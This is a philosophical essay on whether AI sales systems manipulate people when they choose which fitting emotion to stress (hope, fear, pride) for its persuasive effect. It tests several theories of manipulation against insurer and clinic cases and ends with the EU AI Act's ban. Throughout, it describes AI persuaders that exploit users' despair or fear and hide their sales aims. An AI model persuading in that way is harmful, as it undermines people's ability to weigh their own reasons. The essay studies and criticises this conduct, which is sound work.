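| By merit | Fear | Fear | The facts about the houses and the policy |
| By what is missing | Resentment of the price | Fear | What each owner is already thinking about |
| By effect | Fear | Pride | How each owner would respond to each appeal |

Choosing by merit gives both neighbours the same appeal because their situations are alike. The other two rules require the insurer to know something about each owner's mind. An honest adviser who wanted to point Ana towards the price would have to find out what worried her as carefully as a salesman would. Using personal information therefore can't be what separates manipulation from good advice.

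The rules can also lead to the same choice. Whether the insurer chose by merit or by effect, it would appeal to Ana's fear, so nobody could tell from her conversation alone which rule it had followed.

### The same words, chosen for different reasons

Suppose a seriously ill patient is close to refusing treatment out of despair, even though she knows that about 60 percent of treated patients recover. Both hope and fear fit her situation. Her doctor tells her, "Most people who have this treatment recover, and you could well be one of them." The doctor stresses hope because the patient has lost sight of it.

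A sales system at a private clinic sends the same sentence to another patient with the same illness and despair, because its model predicts that hope will lead her to book.

At another clinic, the software draws one of the fitting emotions at random and happens to draw hope. A fourth persuader, a large chain of clinics, chooses which emotion to stress to each patient according to what will sell. It stresses hope to some, fear of the illness to others, and anger at the price to people who are likely to respond by choosing its cheaper payment plan. The chain stresses every fitting emotion to someone, but no patient hears about them all, and the despairing patient hears only the sentence about hope.

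The words, the facts and the patient's condition are the same in all four cases, so any moral difference must lie in why each persuader chose hope or in what it would have done with someone else. The doctor would have talked to an overconfident patient about the risk of failure. The sales system would have kept stressing hope as long as hope brought in bookings, and it would have left this patient in despair if despairing patients had turned out to spend more.

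### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. An ideal emotion is appropriate to the situation and makes things stand out only as much as they matter to the decision.

Someone can therefore manipulate a person through an emotion that is fitting. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is anxious because her employer may be planning lay-offs, and Jack reminds her of this to make her anxious enough to give in. Her anxiety may be reasonable, but it has no bearing on which family to visit.

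For Noggle, the ideals that count are the ones the influencer believes in. He compares manipulation with lying. A liar says what he believes is false, even if it happens to be true. The doctor sincerely thinks her patient ought to feel more hope, so she isn't manipulating the patient. Noggle's similar example is someone who vividly describes starving children so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. He calls this a kind of counselling.

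He also calls an attempt to influence someone manipulative only if it is an attempt to move her further from the ideal than she already is. Without this condition, nearly every short message would be manipulative, because it has to leave out something relevant. A one-sided sentence about hope can bring a despairing patient closer to a balanced view. More talk of rising water could move Ana further from one, because she already thinks about little else.

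The sales system is harder to judge because the answer depends on what the clinic's managers believe. They are manipulating patients if they believe patients should weigh hope against the risk of failure and use the system to stop them from doing so, but not if they sincerely believe that every patient ought to feel hopeful. Noggle accepts that a sincere advertiser isn't manipulating people, though he adds that influence can be wrong without being manipulative.

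The managers probably have no opinion about what a patient should feel. They asked for more bookings, and the software appeals to hope because that produces them. If so, nobody is trying to lead the patient astray, and on Noggle's account nobody manipulates her. That is hard to accept, because a company could then escape the charge of manipulation by never asking what its software does to people.

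### Falling short of the ideal

The philosopher Anne Barnhill uses similar ideals but focuses on the effect on the person being influenced. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), she defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically or probably against their interests.

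In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk quotes an example from Barnhill that shows how her account differs from Noggle's. Mike thinks New York is dangerous, and he keeps telling his daughter Janice how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes there. She feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. Mike believes she ought to feel extremely guilty, so on Noggle's account he isn't manipulating her, but Barnhill counts it as manipulation.

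Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the ideals are the influencer's own or objective. If they are objective, the same judgment applies to the doctor and the sales system. Both patients read the same sentence and presumably feel the same hope, so if the facts support that hope, neither persuader has manipulated anyone. The system would be manipulating only the patients whose hope it raised beyond what the facts support.

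A patient has little to complain about if an AI persuader tells her exactly what a good doctor would have told her. But she is lucky to end up with the right feelings, since the system appealed to hope because it would persuade her, not because her situation warranted it.

The part about interests causes a different problem. An insurer might get Ana to buy cover she badly needs by inflating her fear far beyond the real danger. Barnhill could still call this manipulation, because inflated fear is typically bad for people. But then whether the insurer manipulated Ana would depend partly on how such fear usually affects others.

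### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically exploits a person's vulnerabilities, and the three writers find it more worrying the more closely it targets those vulnerabilities.

A patient who gets a hopeful message from a clinic will probably assume that it reflects a medical judgement about her. She can't easily learn that a model picked it to increase bookings, so the influence is hidden, and it works through her despair. The doctor doesn't announce her reasons either, but a patient can easily guess that her doctor is trying to encourage her. On this theory, if the doctor took care to hide this, she would also be manipulating her patient, however kind her motives.

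The theory also makes it too easy for persuaders to avoid the charge of manipulation by disclosing what they are doing. If the clinic explained its system on the booking page, it would no longer be hiding anything. But in experiments by Carrella and colleagues, warning people that an ad matched their personality made little difference to how persuasive they found it. Under this theory, then, a clinic might stop manipulating its patients while still influencing them almost as much as before.

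Klenk argues that manipulation can happen in the open. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online advertising who hasn't planned on having children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly why she sees them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision.

Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence theory makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. If an insurer used the same secretly chosen appeal to pride on Ben and a neighbour, and only the neighbour saw through it, the theory would imply that the insurer manipulated only Ben. Governments might conclude that they should teach people to be more vigilant, when they ought to regulate the companies.

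### Indifference to reasons

Klenk's own theory is that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to make someone do, think or feel something without caring whether the method reveals reasons for it. Influence can be careless in this sense and still involve great skill and planning.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies the idea to AI systems, whose goals can come from their function instead of anyone's intentions. A customer service chatbot optimized for sales could manipulate people even if its makers didn't intend it to. This avoids the difficulty with managers who have no opinion about what patients should feel. It also distinguishes the doctor, who chose hope because it showed her patient a reason for treatment that despair had hidden, from the sales system, which chose hope to get a booking.

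Klenk suggests detecting indifference by comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons to that particular person. A system with that aim would have sent the despairing patient the same sentence, so the comparison shows no difference in that case. Investigators would also have to test the system on overconfident patients. If it stressed hope to them too, when a good doctor would have mentioned the risk, that would be evidence of indifference that no single message could provide.

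The theory has trouble with a persuader that is honest but selective. Suppose the clinic lets its system stress only emotions that fit. In the paper on online manipulation, Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who would have used the same method even if it revealed no reasons. That isn't true of this system, which would have dropped hope if the patient had no chance of recovery. In the paper on generative AI, the test is whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of method. That aim may explain why the system considers only fitting emotions, but it doesn't explain why it picks hope over the others. So in the case that matters most here, the system seems to count as manipulative by the second test but not by the first.

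The formal definition also covers only reasons *for* doing what the manipulator wants. An insurer could carefully show Ana every good reason to buy, never dwell on the unfair price, and still not count as careless under this definition. Noggle's ideal of attending to whatever is relevant does include the price.

Klenk worries that all generative AI might be manipulative on his view. Calling a use "manipulative" would then no longer help people tell legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

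### Random choice and divided audiences

The clinic that draws emotions at random and the chain that divides them among its patients put further pressure on the theories.

| Theory | Emotion drawn at random | Emotions divided among patients |
|---|---|---|
| Noggle | Not manipulative, unless the clinic expects the draw to mislead the patient | Manipulative towards patients whom the chain believes it is leading away from a balanced view |
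| Barnhill | Depends on how the patient ends up feeling | Depends on how each patient ends up feeling |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Hidden if patients assume that a clinician chose the message, but aimed at no one's vulnerabilities | Hidden, and aimed at what the chain knows about each patient |
| Klenk | Manipulative if the clinic wants the booking and doesn't care which reasons patients see | Manipulative, because the chain chose each emotion for its effect |

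The random draw is a difficulty for Klenk's view. A random choice is made with no more concern for a patient's reasons than the sales system's choice, yet it seems less objectionable. One explanation is that it doesn't use anything about the patient to persuade her. It may leave out an emotion that would have made her hesitate, but only by chance, whereas the sales system is most likely to leave out those emotions.

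The chain could argue that it withholds nothing, since its messages taken together appeal to hope, fear and anger. But each patient has to make her own decision. If anger at the price would have sent her to a cheaper clinic, it doesn't help her that a stranger heard about the price. Many readers of a newspaper that prints opposing columns also see only one side, but they can turn the page and read the other.

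### The argument against choosing by effect

Klenk's theory supplies the most direct argument that choosing by effect is manipulative even when every emotion fits:

1. A persuader that chooses by effect stresses one fitting emotion over another because it expects that emotion to produce the sale.
2. Whether the emotion shows the person a reason they need to see plays no part in this choice.
3. A persuader manipulates someone if it picks a means of influence for its effect and disregards whether that means reveals reasons.
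4. This applies to the choice among fitting emotions as well as to the decision to use only fitting ones.
5. Therefore, choosing by effect is manipulative even when every emotion fits.

The first premise only restates the rule. Someone could challenge the second on the grounds that people's responses are evidence of their reasons. Ben may respond to pride because his family matters to him more than the house does, and a model that predicts this captures something about what he values. But the model uses people's reasons only as far as they predict what people buy, and it would make equal use of a tendency to buy things in a panic.

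Noggle and Barnhill would reject the third premise, since on their accounts a persuader can be indifferent to someone's reasons without leading her astray. Even on Klenk's account, showing that the insurer manipulates Ana would not by itself show that it wrongs her, because he thinks that parents often influence young children carelessly, in his sense, and that this is often permissible.

Whether honesty is a sufficient defence depends on the fourth premise. An insurer that stresses only fitting emotions does show some regard for the truth, but it could still pick, from a dozen fair appeals, whichever one best kept each customer from asking for another quote. The premise seems right to that extent, since the insurer's honesty doesn't explain its choice among those appeals, which is the choice that matters to Ana.

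If the argument is sound, however, it also applies to a printed leaflet, because an insurer that tests several appeals and prints the one that works best overall is also choosing by effect. And the doctor chose for one person without manipulating her. So choosing per person is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

Choosing an appeal for each person can still make manipulation worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen thinks that manipulation has no strict definition and comes in degrees. In his view, influence is more manipulative the more it intrudes on someone's thinking, exploits their psychological weaknesses, hides how it works and departs from what people would expect in the situation. A chatbot that works out what frightens Ana and then dwells on it could do all of this, while a leaflet about flooding does little of it.

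### Two replies

Adapting to an audience isn't manipulative in itself. Good speakers do it, as Plato's Socrates recommended, and few people would object to a teacher who explains probability with football scores to a student who loves football. But the teacher uses football to help the student follow the reasoning, and would drop it if it didn't help. The sales system adapts to get the patient to book, even if that means abandoning the reasoning.

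Defenders of deliberate framing sometimes add that a speaker has to emphasize something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, and Jones uses this as cover to shove a rival candidate out just as the doors close. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the shove. But the analogy shows only that "I had to emphasize something" is a poor excuse. It doesn't settle whether the insurer harmed Ana, which is still in dispute, whereas Jones clearly harmed his rival.

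The standard for human speakers may also be wrong for AI. The political theorist Keith Dowding has proposed that persuaders in a democracy should appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. A candidate who is both angry and hopeful could then stress either emotion to suit her audience. A chatbot presumably has no fear of the river, so it would fail this condition whatever it stressed, unless the feelings of the people behind it count instead. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on manipulation than people ordinarily do.

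The other reply is that the reasons remain sound. Ana is in danger, and the policy would pay for the damage. The philosopher Claudia Mills defines manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and on that definition the insurer has not manipulated her. But Mills also observes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", and a persuader can treat good reasons that way too.

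Sound reasons can also lead to a poor decision. Suppose Ana has three good reasons to buy the policy today and four equally weighty reasons to get another quote first. If the chatbot emphasizes the first three, she may buy today without acting on a bad reason. Massimo Renzo describes manipulation as intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, which would cover this case if the insurer intended the interference. The insurer's defence is much better if no other company would insure her street, because seeking another quote would have gained her nothing.

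The seriousness of the wrong may depend on who is persuading. Patricia Greenspan suggests that when manipulation is wrong, it violates the terms of the relationship. Ana knows that an insurer's chatbot is there to sell insurance, but patients expect a clinic to put their health first, so the clinic betrays more trust if it chooses its emphasis by effect. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. On this view, using a patient's medical records without permission could make the clinic's persuasion wrong. If the clinic infringed none of the patient's rights, the way it chose its emphasis would not by itself wrong the patient.

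### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

Radel-Cormann's *Prohibited AI practices* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban targets AI practices that manipulate people without their noticing, even if nobody intended to. However, the system must also materially distort people's behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines distinguish this from "lawful persuasion", which DLA Piper (2025) describes as appealing to reason and emotions while explaining the system's objectives and how it works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that lawful persuasion must allow free and informed consent. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities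 covers only those that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, so despair alone would not count. The manipulation ban doesn't apply to the doctor, who isn't an AI system. The clinic's sales system conceals its objective, so it probably wouldn't count as lawful persuasion, but a patient who books a treatment that suits her has probably suffered no significant harm. The same is true of patients of the other two clinics, and of Ana if she needs the cover and can afford it. The ban could apply if one of these systems talked people into dangerous treatment or ruinous debt, even if every emotion it stressed was fitting.
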